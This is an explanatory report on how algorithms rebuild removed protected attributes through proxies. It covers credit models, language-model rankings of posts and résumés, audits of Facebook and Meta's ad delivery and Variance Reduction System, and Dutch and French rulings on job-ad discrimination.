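An operator who finds that gender can still be predicted can also delete the inputs that reveal it. Ceccon and colleagues tested this on standard datasets in which the protected attribute was never an input. They deleted the input most correlated with the attribute, retrained the model, and repeated this until a classifier could no longer predict the attribute better than chance.

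They combined these deletions with deliberate errors in the training data. In the Adult census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, they relabelled some high-earning women as low earners. They left the test labels correct and measured the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of high-earning men whom the model identifies as high earners minus the same share for women.

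With all the inputs in place, the gap was 8 percentage points before any relabelling. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women raised it to 21 points, and relabelling all of them raised it to 55. Each deletion made the gap grow more slowly as the number of false labels increased. In Folktables, a newer set of American census data in which the model predicts employment, the gap between white people and others was only 5 points at the start and 9 with every label changed, so deletion had less of a gap to reduce.

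The difference comes from the strength of the proxies. A model can learn to underrate women in particular only if its inputs reveal who is a woman. The inputs in the Adult data predict gender with an AUC of 0.93, while those in Folktables predict race with an AUC of only 0.68. With weak proxies, the false labels affect predictions for everyone, and in Folktables the true positive rate fell for white people too. Deleting the sensitive input can therefore make a model fairer between groups by spreading the errors more evenly, without correcting the labels that caused them.

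Deletion also helped in one test with the original labels. Ceccon and colleagues treated marital status in the Adult data as the protected attribute and removed the input most correlated with it. This greatly reduced the gaps between groups in true positive rates and in how often the model predicted a high income. The same step made almost no difference in the Folktables data.

These results support deletion, at least where a few inputs carry most of the information about the attribute. The input they removed from the Adult data was probably "relationship", the near-copy of marital status that Datta and colleagues' search had found. If so, keeping "relationship" had effectively left the protected attribute in the model, and removing it made a large difference.

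### Credit models with weak and strong proxies

Proxies for gender were weak in a credit dataset from Taiwan. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, used the records of 30,000 customers to predict who would default. They tried two kinds of model and three ways of balancing the data, each with and without non-financial inputs such as age and marital status. They also trained models to predict gender from the remaining inputs. The highest AUC was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and gender was easier to predict when the inputs included age and marital status.

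If the scores again follow bell curves and the groups are equal in size, an AUC of 0.65 corresponds to an R² of about 0.07, so only about 7% of a gap that depended on gender alone would return. Standard fairness measures were close to ideal in all twelve set-ups. Navya and colleagues argue that these measures miss a hidden bias, and point out that a customer's credit limit helps predict both default and gender. But that does not show that the limit predicts default because of gender. The results would also be expected if gender had little effect on the predictions in the first place.

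The models may have been too inaccurate to reveal much either way. They were right 76 to 78% of the time, while about 75% of customers did not default. If the test data had the same mix, predicting that every customer would repay would have been right almost as often.

The proxies were stronger in American mortgage data. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, simulated a lender that trains a machine-learning model on 2,000 applications from the Boston area, with more than 40 variables each, and applies it to 2,000 others. The applications are real, but Gillis simulated the defaults by modelling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the rejection rates to match published default rates. The simulated defaults could therefore reflect any discrimination by the lenders.

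The other variables predicted whether an applicant was older than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.9. According to the article's graph, they also identified Black applicants more accurately than postal areas did, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.79, though the two figures are reversed in its text. A lender that removed only postcodes would have left much of the information about race in the data.

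Without race as an input, the model still predicted a higher median risk for minority applicants than for white ones. When Gillis also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap became smaller but did not disappear. It shrank partly because a model with fewer variables separates all applicants less, whatever their race. Gillis also found that a model limited to a small set of traditional variables predicted defaults less accurately.

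Removing race from a model's inputs can also widen the gap between groups in its predictions. Gillis gives the example of a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability when colleges discriminate against minority applicants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of each group has high ability, and that 5% of high-ability people default compared with 15% of the rest. Every high-ability white applicant attended college, but only half of the high-ability minority applicants did, and nobody else attended. The true default rate is 10% in both groups. A model that includes race predicts an average of 10% for each group because it can learn that not attending college is a weaker sign of low ability for minority applicants. If the groups are of equal size, a model without race predicts an average of 9% for white applicants and 11% for minority applicants.

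### How much of the lending gap comes from reconstructing race

Gillis does not calculate how much of the remaining gap comes from the model's use of proxies for race. As in Yang and Dobbie's example, an analyst would need a model trained with race to separate what each variable predicts within a racial group from what it adds by revealing race. The fact that the gap remains after eleven deletions does not establish the proxies' share, because variables such as debt and income could predict default within each group.

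Gillis also cites work by the economist Andreas Fuster and others, who estimated what would happen if mortgage lenders adopted machine learning. More people would get loans and the racial gap in approvals would narrow slightly, but the gap in interest rates would widen, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more. A more flexible model may be better at inferring race, but it may also be better at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones of the same race, so the wider gap in rates can't be attributed wholly to the model reconstructing race.

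Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform whose models exclude race and gender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that these borrowers received relatively favourable prices. The researchers trace the differences to miscalibration, a mismatch between predicted and actual risks.

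If the remaining inputs had revealed race and gender perfectly, an accurate model could have predicted each group's risk correctly without receiving either attribute. The mispricing therefore suggests that the model reconstructed them only partly, although other model errors could also have caused it. "Favourable" here means a low interest rate relative to the borrower's risk, so Black borrowers could still have paid higher rates on average.

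## Language models that rank posts and jobs without being told who people are

The podcast and credit models in the previous section learned from records of the decisions they were meant to predict, so researchers could retrain them without gender or race. A general-purpose language model is already trained, so an operator who uses one to rank posts mainly controls the text it receives. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, report that by November 2025 X was ranking its feeds with Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Bluesky has since launched Attie, which uses Anthropic's Claude to build a feed from a user's description. Operators can leave the author's age or the reader's gender out of the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining*, note that this is not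 enough when behavioural data contain the same patterns, as the podcast histories did.

### Ten posts out of every hundred

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, tests what happens when a model sees only the words of a post. They took 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 members of a YouGov survey panel, who had reported nine traits, including age, gender, race, ideology, education and income. They sorted the posts by date and divided them into 100 pools of 100.

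GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked ten posts from every pool. The researchers repeated this with six instructions. One simply said to rank the posts, and the others asked for posts that were interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative or likely to start a debate. They also varied the information that came with the text:

| Level | What the model received |
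|---|---|
| 1 | The text of each post |
| 2 | Text and account figures, such as the author's follower count |
| 3 | Text and the post's date, likes and retweets |
| 4 | Text, account figures and post figures |
| 5 | All of these and the author's nine survey traits |

Every combination used the same pools, so differences between the picks come almost entirely from the model, the instruction or the information.

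The survey answers are a much better source for authors' traits than the method in *Polarization by Default*, which used two other language models to infer them from profiles and posts. In that audit, left-leaning authors gained 9.0 percentage points and right-leaning authors lost 4.2, while in the new experiment both groups gained. Inference errors may not explain the whole change, because the two studies used different posts and partly different models. But when one model infers people's politics from their wording and another ranks the same wording, inference errors can look like ranking bias.

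### What the models picked from text alone

Pagan and colleagues measure a gap as a group's share of the picked posts minus its share of the posts passed over. When the models received only the text of posts, authors aged 65 and over gained 3.5 percentage points, averaged over models and instructions, while those aged 25 to 34 lost 2.7. Left-leaning authors gained 3.8 points and right-leaning authors 2.6, while centrists lost 4.9. Black authors lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points, depending on the model. Claude and Gemini favoured posts by men, and GPT-4o Mini mildly favoured posts by women.

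People aged 65 and over make up 18% of the panel. If they also wrote 18% of the posts, the models picked about 11.8% of their posts and 9.6% of everyone else's. If centrists' share of the posts also matched their share of the panel, the models picked about 8.6% of centrists' posts and 10.6% of everyone else's.

Topic seems to be the main reason for the age gap. News and social concerns account for 15.3% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over, although the youngest group contains only about 16 people. All three models were more likely to pick posts on this topic. When they were simply told to rank the posts, the topic's share was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they picked than among the rest. Since 34.7% of all posts were on this topic, the models must have picked about 17% of news posts and 6% of others. At those rates, topic alone would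 lead them to pick 11.5% of the oldest group's posts and 7.9% of the youngest group's, without any information about age.

The models also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and they tended to pass over posts that mentioned other users. The average gap across all nine traits was 1.0 to 1.4 points when the researchers asked for interesting, popular or engaging posts, but 3.1 points when they asked for posts that would start a debate. Older authors were 1.7 points behind under the "popular" instruction and 11.5 points ahead under the "debate" one. An operator could therefore change which age group benefits by rewording one sentence, without mentioning age.

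Pagan and colleagues used a regression to test how much the posts' measured content explained the association between authors' traits and selection. It compared posts within the same pool, first with traits alone and then with topic, length, sentiment and other text features added. With traits alone, 78 associations were statistically significant. Adding the content features cut the median coefficient by 32.8%, and 25 of the 78 lost significance. The advantage of the oldest authors remained for all three models, while the disadvantage of Black authors remained only for Claude.

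Some of the remainder may come from unmeasured features of language. The models may also have inferred authors' traits from their posts. In a separate test, the researchers asked them to do this from single posts. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude was 79% accurate on race, no better than always answering "White", and identified only 17% of Black authors. These results are weak evidence that the models did not infer authors' traits when ranking, because a model's output can depend on information that it does not report when asked.

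### Follower counts that return through likes

The experiment also shows how a hidden input can return through a visible one. When the models saw only text, follower counts explained 0.4% of the variation in which posts they picked. This rose to only 0.6% when the researchers showed them follower counts and other account figures, but to 1.2% when they instead showed likes and retweets and kept follower counts hidden. Large accounts get more likes, so a model that favours well-liked posts also favours large accounts.

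Picked posts came from accounts with an average of about 57,000 followers when only the text was shown, and about 116,000 when likes and retweets were shown too. The median follower count in the data is 133, so a few very large accounts dominate these averages.

GPT-4o Mini behaved much as expected from the earlier test for substitutes. When it received account figures in addition to likes and retweets, the share of variation in its picks explained by likes fell from 2.0% to 0.9%, which suggests that likes had partly served as a proxy for information about the author. The share explained by follower counts also fell, from 1.2% to 0.5%, so hiding those counts had made the model's picks depend on them more. These shares changed little for Claude and Gemini.

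Engagement figures also generally widened the gaps between groups. The next table compares the picks made from text alone with those made from all the information. It gives medians over models and instructions, so its figures differ slightly from the averages above.

| Group | Text only | All information |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +4.0 | +8.2 |
| Centrist | −5.0 | −9.1 |
| Right-leaning | +2.1 | +1.0 |
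| Republican | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| High-school education | −3.2 | −5.7 |
| Highest income bracket | +3.7 | +6.8 |
| Black | −2.1 | −2.4 |

Older authors were one exception, because they lost part of their advantage when engagement figures appeared. The source of the gaps varied with the instruction. When the researchers asked for posts that would start a debate, 72% of the total skew came from the text and 15% from engagement and account figures. When they asked for engaging posts, the shares were 29% and 58%.

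Disclosing the traits that writers reported in the survey changed the models' picks little. If the models had been using the text mainly to infer age or race, being given those traits should have changed their picks more. A model that favours news will favour it whoever writes it, so topic here is more like the genetic test for sickle-cell anaemia than a substitute for a deleted input. But developers may have trained these models not to act on stated traits, so a model could ignore the label and still respond to the wording. Pagan and colleagues limit the finding to explicit disclosure in this set-up.

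The effects on any single post are small. Ideology, the trait most strongly associated with selection, explained about 0.4% of the variation in the text-only picks, compared with 4.4% for topic. But if a model picks a group's posts a fifth less often, the group still loses a good deal of visibility over thousands of posts.

The same gaps are less certain to appear in a live feed. The experiment had no personalisation or user feedback, and the panel is older and more centrist than Twitter's users. Its 17 Asian authors are too few for a reliable estimate. The models, especially GPT-4o Mini, were also older and cheaper than the best available when the paper appeared, and newer ones may favour different content. Platforms still have a reason to use small models, because cost matters at high volume. X, for example, planned for Grok to process more than 100 million posts a day.

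### Résumés without names

Employers who remove names from résumés face a similar problem. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 variants of each. The variants listed the same qualifications but different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders.

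The language model Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.972. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Without the languages the score fell to 0.130, so language was nearly a proxy for ethnicity by itself. The model needed a combination of inputs to identify gender as accurately. Its score was 0.474 with languages alone, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

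The researchers then had 18 models compare each variant with a version that lacked these details. Variants that suggested a Chinese man did best, with an average rank of 1.32 among the eight groups, and those that suggested Indian candidates did worst. The win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Some details, such as a robotics club, could be relevant to a job. But when Tan and colleagues varied only the stated language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested, although none of the advertisements required a language. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the figures measure the models' sensitivity to such cues and don't estimate how much real applicants are disadvantaged.

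Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias in a different direction, with models favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Models also became biased when an anonymised résumé mentioned an alumni group at Morehouse College, where most students are Black, or at Emory University, where most are white. The two studies differ in country, cues and instructions, so neither shows which groups a given employer's system would favour.

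### Telling the model to be fair

An operator who can't retrain a language model can instruct it to ignore identity. Earlier researchers had found that this worked in simple hiring tests, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed it. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12% between groups, despite the same anti-bias instructions. The models' explanations for their decisions sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

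Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, tested three such instructions on job and news recommendations. They gave three small models ten items from a user's history and asked for five recommendations, first for "this user" and then for "her", "him", "them" or someone in a role that implies an age, such as "a senior citizen". They compared each list with the one for "this user" and measured how much the similarity differed between groups.

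In the best case, an instruction to reflect on potential biases cut the variation between age groups in job recommendations from 0.208 to 0.054. But for another model, Gemma 2, all three instructions made job recommendations less even between genders. The difference between the most and least affected groups rose from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180.

A low score on this measure can also be misleading. In the news test, the scores for age were close to zero with or without the instructions, because the lists for every age group had almost nothing in common with the neutral list. This result scores as fair because the cue changed each age group's recommendations about equally.

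Some instructions meant to prevent bias over-corrected. When the prompt included an instruction to avoid gender bias and referred to the user as "her", the recommendations shifted towards women's achievements and women's sports, while the lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. Rotar and colleagues think this happened because the instruction named the attribute. With such an instruction, a woman would get different news from a man who had read the same articles.

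Related tests give little reason to rely on prompts to reduce bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried two anti-bias prompts for hiring, and neither consistently produced less bias than the ordinary prompt. Tan and colleagues asked models to explain their choices first, which helped some models and made others worse. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026), users hinted at their race, gender or age in conversation and then asked for film recommendations. Hints that a user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that a user was white did not significantly change any model's recommendations. Telling the models to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping.

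### Different cues give different answers

The way these tests signal identity can decide their results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement, and gender through the same cues except dialect.

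For both race and gender, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Results based on names rarely disagreed with the majority. For race, results based on dialect disagreed with it in six of the nine combinations, and those based on conversation histories did in five. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) describes conversation histories as the most realistic cue, because they are present in every exchange after the first message.

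Tonneau and colleagues tested how dialect affects language models' advice rather than their rankings. When asked to infer users' race, a model called OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. A language model can therefore treat a group's way of writing differently without identifying the group, and an auditor who only swaps the names on résumés or posts could miss the difference.

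## Audits of advertising and job platforms after inputs were removed

In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others over letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing housing advertisements. Facebook agreed to remove eight profile fields from a tool that advertisers use to find an audience, but only for advertisements about housing, jobs and credit. The original tool stayed in use for everything else, so outsiders could run the same advertisement through both versions and compare the people it reached, as Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) did in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*.

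### One advertisement, two tools

The original tool, Lookalike Audiences, takes a list of people from an advertiser and finds other users who share "common qualities" with them. The restricted version, Special Ad Audiences, does the same without using age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, postcode or the profile field "interested in". The settlement allowed the restricted version to keep using country, region, profession and field of study, and Facebook said this version relied on similarities in online behaviour. Profession and field of study are each weak proxies for gender, and online behaviour can be a combined proxy, as listening histories are on a music service.

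The auditors built their lists from voter records, which are public in New York and North Carolina and include each voter's age and gender. One list of 10,000 New Yorkers was all women, another was all men, and others were mixtures. The auditors used each tool to create one audience from each list, always at the smallest size available, 1% of the American population. They then showed every audience a plain advertisement for Google's search engine and took the viewers' gender from Facebook's reports. Facebook did not check whether advertisements labelled as housing, job or credit advertisements really were, so the auditors could use the same advertisement with both tools.

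With the all-women list, the audience the advertisement reached through the old tool was 96.1% women, according to the paper's introduction (its results section gives "over 97%"). Through the new tool, it was 91.2% women. With the all-men list, the audience was over 99% men with the old tool and over 95% men with the new one. Switching from the all-men list to the all-women list raised the share of women by about 95 percentage points with the old tool and about 86 with the new one, so roughly nine tenths of the effect remained after the inputs were removed.

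The advertisement also skewed towards men for reasons unrelated to the list. When the auditors gave the old tool a list of half men and half women, the advertisement reached about 70% men. They attributed this to competition from other advertisers or to Facebook's delivery system. If the new tool had picked up nothing about gender from the all-women list, the advertisement would probably have reached about 30% women with that list too.

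The auditors had chosen the women for their lists only because New York's voter rolls recorded them as women, so the women had little else in common. The similarities the tool found among them must therefore mostly have been traits that correlate with gender, which is strong evidence that a live system was using proxies. The experiment could not identify those proxies. It also relied on Facebook's description of how the two tools differed, though Sapiezynski and colleagues say they do not believe that Facebook implemented the change incorrectly or broke the settlement.

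### Age, race and politics

Viewers' ages reflected the ages of the people on the list just as clearly. The average viewer was about 22 with either tool when everyone on the list was aged 18 to 24, and between 57 and 63 when everyone was 65 or over. For the older lists, the new tool's viewers were slightly closer in age to the typical Facebook user. Lists that mixed the youngest and oldest voters also gave similar results with both tools.

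Facebook does not report viewers' race or politics, so the auditors inferred these from its estimates of audience size. In one example, an advertisement to a large list of white North Carolina voters could reach 81,000 people a day, and an advertisement to a Lookalike audience in the state could reach 397,000. When they excluded the white voters from the Lookalike audience, its reach fell by 37,000. About 46% of the reachable white voters were therefore in that audience. The auditors repeated the procedure with Black voters for comparison.

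| Advertiser's list | Old tool: same group / other group | Ratio | New tool: same group / other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 61.0% / 16.0% | 3.8 | 62.3% / 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | 42.0% / 16.9% | 2.5 | 35.8% / 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Democrats | 51.6% / 31.8% | 1.6 | 42.2% / 25.8% | 1.6 |
| Republicans | 50.0% / 28.1% | 1.8 | 47.0% / 25.0% | 1.9 |

In the first row, the old tool's audience contained 61% of the known Black voters and 16% of the known white voters. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the new tool as slightly less skewed, and this was true for race when they repeated the test with 20 lists of each group. In the table, though, the new tool generally included fewer voters from both groups, and the ratios between the groups stayed the same or rose.

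The results for race are weaker than those for gender and age because most people in each audience did not appear in the voter records. The auditors call the race findings suggestive rather than conclusive. Race was not one of the eight deleted fields, so the comparison tests whether removing postcode, school and other possible proxies reduced the racial skew. There was no sign of a large reduction.

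### An employer that wants more people like its staff

A company might use such a tool to advertise jobs to people who resemble its current employees, trusting the tool to ignore age and gender. The auditors tried this with Facebook as the employer. They generated every possible "@fb.com" address with two to five letters before the "@", more than 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. For comparison, they made a second list of 11,000 users from random American phone numbers. They turned each list into a Special Ad audience and showed both audiences the same generic job advertisement at the same time and with the same budget.

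Men made up 88% of the audience based on Facebook's staff and 54% of the other. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% and 15%, respectively. California accounted for 47% of the views in the staff-based audience and 2% in the other, which suggests that the guessed addresses belonged to employees. The auditors did not run this test with the old tool, so they could not estimate what removing the inputs changed. But the test shows that an employer with a mostly young, male workforce could get a mostly young, male audience from a tool that received neither age nor gender.

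### Choosing an audience and delivering an advertisement

An audience is only the set of people who could see an advertisement. Facebook then decides who does see it by holding an auction whenever a user has space for one. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, each advertisement competes on this score:

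total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Two people in the same audience can therefore have very different chances of seeing a job ad.

Sapiezynski and colleagues isolated this stage by showing advertisements for supermarket jobs and for jobs in artificial intelligence (AI) to the same Special Ad audience, the one based on random phone numbers. Women made up 72% of the viewers of the supermarket advertisement, most of them aged 35 or over. Men made up 66% of the viewers of the AI advertisement, and nearly all viewers were under 35.

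Changing the advertisement raised the share of men by 38 percentage points, from 28% to 66%. In the employer test, changing the list moved it by 34 points. An operator that fixed only the audience tool would have left a second source of skew about as large.

However, the skew in delivery is not evidence that a removed input had returned. The 2019 settlement changed what the audience tool could use for these advertisements, but the delivery system may still have received gender directly. Men and women may also have clicked on the two advertisements at different rates, in which case accurate click predictions would produce the same skew.

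### The 2022 settlement

The US Justice Department challenged both stages in June 2022, when it sued Meta, formerly Facebook, over housing advertisements. According to the department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled within days. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements. It also stopped using the tool for job and credit advertisements, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023).

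For ad delivery, the settlement required Meta to build a system that would measure who saw each housing advertisement and correct the imbalance. Meta announced the US launch of this Variance Reduction System (VRS) in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) and promised to extend it to jobs and credit. This reversed the 2019 approach of withholding information from an algorithm, because Meta now had to estimate the race and gender of an advertisement's viewers.

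"Variance" here has a different meaning from the usual statistical one. For each advertisement, Meta compares two sets of shares:

variance = ½ Σ | eligible share of group g − delivered share of group g |

A group's delivered share is its share of the advertisement's impressions, which are the times the advertisement appeared on a screen. Its eligible share is its share of all the advertisements of any kind seen in the past 30 days by people who fit the advertiser's criteria. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. This means that 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the delivered shares to match the eligible shares.

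Once an advertisement is running, VRS raises or lowers its bid for particular users. Suppose the bid is 5, and the platform predicts a 4% chance of a click from one user and 2% from another. Ignoring the quality score, the advertisement is worth 0.20 in the auction for the first user and 0.10 in the auction for the second. If a rival advertisement is worth 0.15 in both, the first advertisement reaches only the first user. If the second user belongs to a group that has seen too little of the advertisement, VRS can double the bid for that user, which raises its value to 0.20 and wins the auction.

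The part of VRS that chooses the direction of the adjustment receives an embedding of the user and the latest variance figures, but not the user's race or gender. It has learned from past data which adjustment tends to reduce the variance. It can presumably do this because the embedding carries information about race and gender, so the redundant encoding that undermines deletion of those inputs helps to correct a skew here. Meta still needs users' race and gender to measure the result. It takes gender from their profiles and estimates race with BISG, which combines surnames with postcodes.

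### Did the correction work?

Meta exceeded the targets for housing advertisements in its settlement with the Justice Department, according to Guidehouse, the consultancy that checked the first reporting period. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance by gender had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of advertisements, and the variance by estimated race no more than 10% for 81%. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but it worked from aggregated data that Meta supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic without showing that the data were accurate. Meta had proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for the review, with the Justice Department's consent.

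Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of advertisements that were identical except that one in each pair was labelled as housing, so that VRS would apply. Because omitting the label from a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules, they advertised other things, including a hair product that they expected to reach mostly Black women and a golf advertisement that they expected to reach mostly white men. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, to an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

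In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it was below 5% with VRS. For gender, the variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The auditors could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses as its baseline, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements that had gone through VRS. This makes the test partly circular, because the variance would still have looked small if VRS had pushed every advertisement towards the same wrong mix. The test is therefore better evidence that VRS makes the audiences of different advertisements more alike than that it brings them to the right mix.

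On average, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people with VRS than without it, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of the six pairs with the hair product, both of the groups compared saw less of the advertisement. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap narrows but nobody gains. They then split the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. These campaigns reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Unlike VRS, they chose recipients openly by race and gender.

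The settlement's measure also has gaps. An advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has equal impressions for men and women. And because the targets count advertisements rather than views, Meta could meet them while exempting the largest campaigns. In a sample of almost 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues say the terms permit such exemptions, but do not claim that Meta makes them.

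### Job advertisements

The Justice Department's case did not cover job advertising. Meta voluntarily extended its Variance Reduction System to job and credit ads, with no binding targets. In December 2022, an association of women truck drivers asked the federal employment regulator to investigate gender and age discrimination in Facebook's job advertising, according to Gupta Wessler's *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022).

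Imana and colleagues' results suggest that the voluntary version was much weaker. Without a label, 60 to 65% of the people who saw the hair product advertisement were Black. With the housing label, the share was 43 to 44%, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. With the job or credit label, it was 55 to 60%, which left the variance above the 10% limit for housing. The comparison covers only one advertisement, repeated on three audiences, so it raises a concern but does not establish how Meta treats job advertisements in general.

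In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (July 2025), Ebadolahi wrote that Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) applied to any ad the advertiser labeled as housing, employment or credit. Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running since then.

### The Dutch and French decisions

In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness ran real job advertisements on Facebook in Europe and let the algorithm choose who saw them. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men accounted for 90.9% of the views of advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and women for 78.6% of the views for jobs such as preschool teacher. In response to an earlier complaint by Global Witness in Britain, Facebook said that its system tries to show people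 the advertisements they will be most interested in.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, ruled on February 18, 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, an account by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute found that the figures from Global Witness created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute also found that the company had a duty to monitor for and neutralise stereotyping by its algorithm, and had not shown that it did so.

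The complainants therefore did not have to show which inputs caused the skew. The ruling is not binding, but a court would have to consider it if the case went further. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) recounts an earlier case in which the same body examined a ranking algorithm. In 2023, it decided that the dating app Breeze was justified in suspecting its own matching algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users.

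France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about Facebook's job advertisements on October 10, 2025. It found that the system discriminated indirectly based on sex and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. A Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed and was considering its options, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

Neither decision is clear evidence about proxies, because the skew could have come from gender itself, from proxies, or from both. Meta had barred advertisers in both countries from targeting job advertisements by gender, but its own delivery system may still have had access to users' gender. According to the Dutch ruling, quoted in Dotto's CNN article *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Meta acknowledged that gender "can be part of the algorithm".

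### Finding the cause from outside and from inside

Paired advertisements are good evidence that a platform, rather than an advertiser, produced a skew. If two job advertisements run at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget, who is online and what rival advertisers pay affect both. Imana and colleagues gave up part of this control in their test of VRS because two copies of one advertisement would have bid against each other. They used separate audiences instead and repeated each test three times.

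Separating a platform's stereotyping from real differences in qualifications is harder. In a 2021 audit, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann advertised delivery jobs with similar qualifications at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. The Instacart advertisement reached relatively more women on Facebook, but the same method found no significant skew on LinkedIn. Qualifications can't explain the Facebook result, but differences in interest still might, and the audit did not show which inputs the ad delivery system had used.

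What is known about Amazon's recruiting software comes mainly from employees, who could see inside the system. Reuters reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) that the company had trained the software on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to these terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The software also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

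These details identify actual proxies, which none of the Facebook audits did. But Reuters relied on people familiar with the project and had no measurements from before and after the edits, so the size of the effect is unknown. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

LinkedIn's job matching affects far more people. A survey of Dutch employers by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, found that 96% post vacancies through platforms such as LinkedIn and 71% search for candidates there. It also found that hardly any check the systems they use for fairness.

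LinkedIn's job-matching algorithms did not receive a person's name, age, gender or race, but they could still recommend more senior jobs to men than to equally qualified women, John Jersin, a former LinkedIn vice president, told MIT Technology Review in 2021. Men were more likely than women to apply for jobs above their level of experience, and the algorithms learned from such behaviour. LinkedIn responded by adding another system to make the results more representative by gender. In 2025 the company said that gender was not a signal in its feed, and the same statement would have been true of its job matching before that correction.

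## Field experiments on social media feeds ranked for engagement

A feed that treats men and women alike can still harm both if its objective leaves out the harm. Since 2020, researchers have run several large experiments to find out how ranking for engagement affects users. Some compared a platform's usual feed with a chronological one, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Others kept the platform's ranking but moved particular kinds of posts up or down. These two kinds of experiment test different things, but people often overlook this, which makes the results look more contradictory than they are.

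### What people engage with and what they want to see

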